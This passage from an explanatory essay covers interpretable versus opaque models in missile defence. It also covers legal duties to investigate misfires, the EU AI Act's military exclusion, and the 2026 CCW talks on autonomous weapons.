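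Researchers disagree about how much less accurate an interpretable model would be than an opaque one. *Algorithmic fog of war* holds that systems facing complex tasks and surroundings often need opaque models to perform well, or to work at all. Rudin considers this trade-off largely a myth, especially for data with a modest number of meaningful features. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

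She also argues more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them may be simple enough to read. Underspecification makes it hard to know what a trained network has learned, but it would then help a developer who searches for a readable model. This is a reason to search, though the developer may still not find one.

Missile defence includes both kinds of problem. A track has a few meaningful features (speed, height, course and IFF reply), so a readable model might well be competitive. A raw radar image has thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that explain a label by showing similar parts of training images, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But these networks measure similarity with learned numbers, so investigators would still have to check whether the match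 was based on the jet's wing or the waves behind it.

Some loss of accuracy could be worth accepting if it made repairs easier. Suppose an opaque model causes ten misfires a year and nobody can improve it. A readable model causes 15 in the first year, but engineers learn enough to halve the number each year. After three years, the opaque model has caused 30 misfires and the readable one about 26. In this invented example, the readable model is better in the long run but worse for the people it endangers in the first year. If the opaque model could also improve through replay and retraining, the readable model might lose this advantage.

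### The duty to investigate

The law of armed conflict requires states to prosecute grave breaches, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and to suppress other violations, which includes investigating and preventing them. According to Just Security, the law does not prescribe a method of investigation or list the evidence to collect. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends "all feasible means", but states largely decide for themselves what is sufficient.

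Investigators have to distinguish a permissible risk, an accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and harm that someone should have foreseen and prevented. Critics have often accused states of calling incidents accidents too readily. A learned component could make it easier for states to do this, because usually nobody could have predicted its exact output, even if the risk was foreseeable.

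The duty also covers only some misfires. If a missile defence shoots down an airliner, the state has to consider whether it violated the law. If the defence shoots down one of the state's own fighters, or fails to fire at a missile, usually no one suspects a violation. The best-documented misfires, at Dhahran, over Kuwait in 2003 and in the Red Sea, all harmed the defenders' own side or an ally. Inquiries into such cases depend mainly on national rules, military practice and political pressure.

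The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is still US policy on autonomous weapons, although the White House has ordered a review. It requires that the weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that those who authorise or operate them act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Wood cites it among the official documents that include explainability as a factor in responsible use. The directive mainly covers approval, testing and use, while separate Pentagon rules govern the reporting and investigation of suspected war crimes.

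### The EU's civilian rules

The European Union's AI Act sets more specific duties, but not for weapons. High-risk systems, which include some that manage critical infrastructure or select job applicants, must automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. People affected by some decisions can also demand an explanation.

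In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. More importantly for missile defence, the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same recognition software for airports and warships might therefore have to keep logs under the Act for the airport but not for the warship. A defence ministry could still write equivalent terms into its contracts.

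### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Missile defences in automatic mode could fit this definition, although the draft left open whether to exclude certain types.

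Under the draft, states and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to machines. It would require states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law. It also calls for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. This would raise the question of whether each new file of weights for a ship's classifier needs a legal review.

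A later draft, from July 2026, went further. One of its paragraphs required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). At the group's final session, Mexico welcomed these terms as a foundation for human control and accountability, according to United Nations transcripts. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships. Missile defences would remain legal under such a rule, although a misfire could still hit an airliner.

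The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records the chairman saying that the report included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria regretted that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The earlier drafts therefore show what states considered, but states may not have agreed to everything in them.

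On 21 November the member states gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law covers the technology. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.
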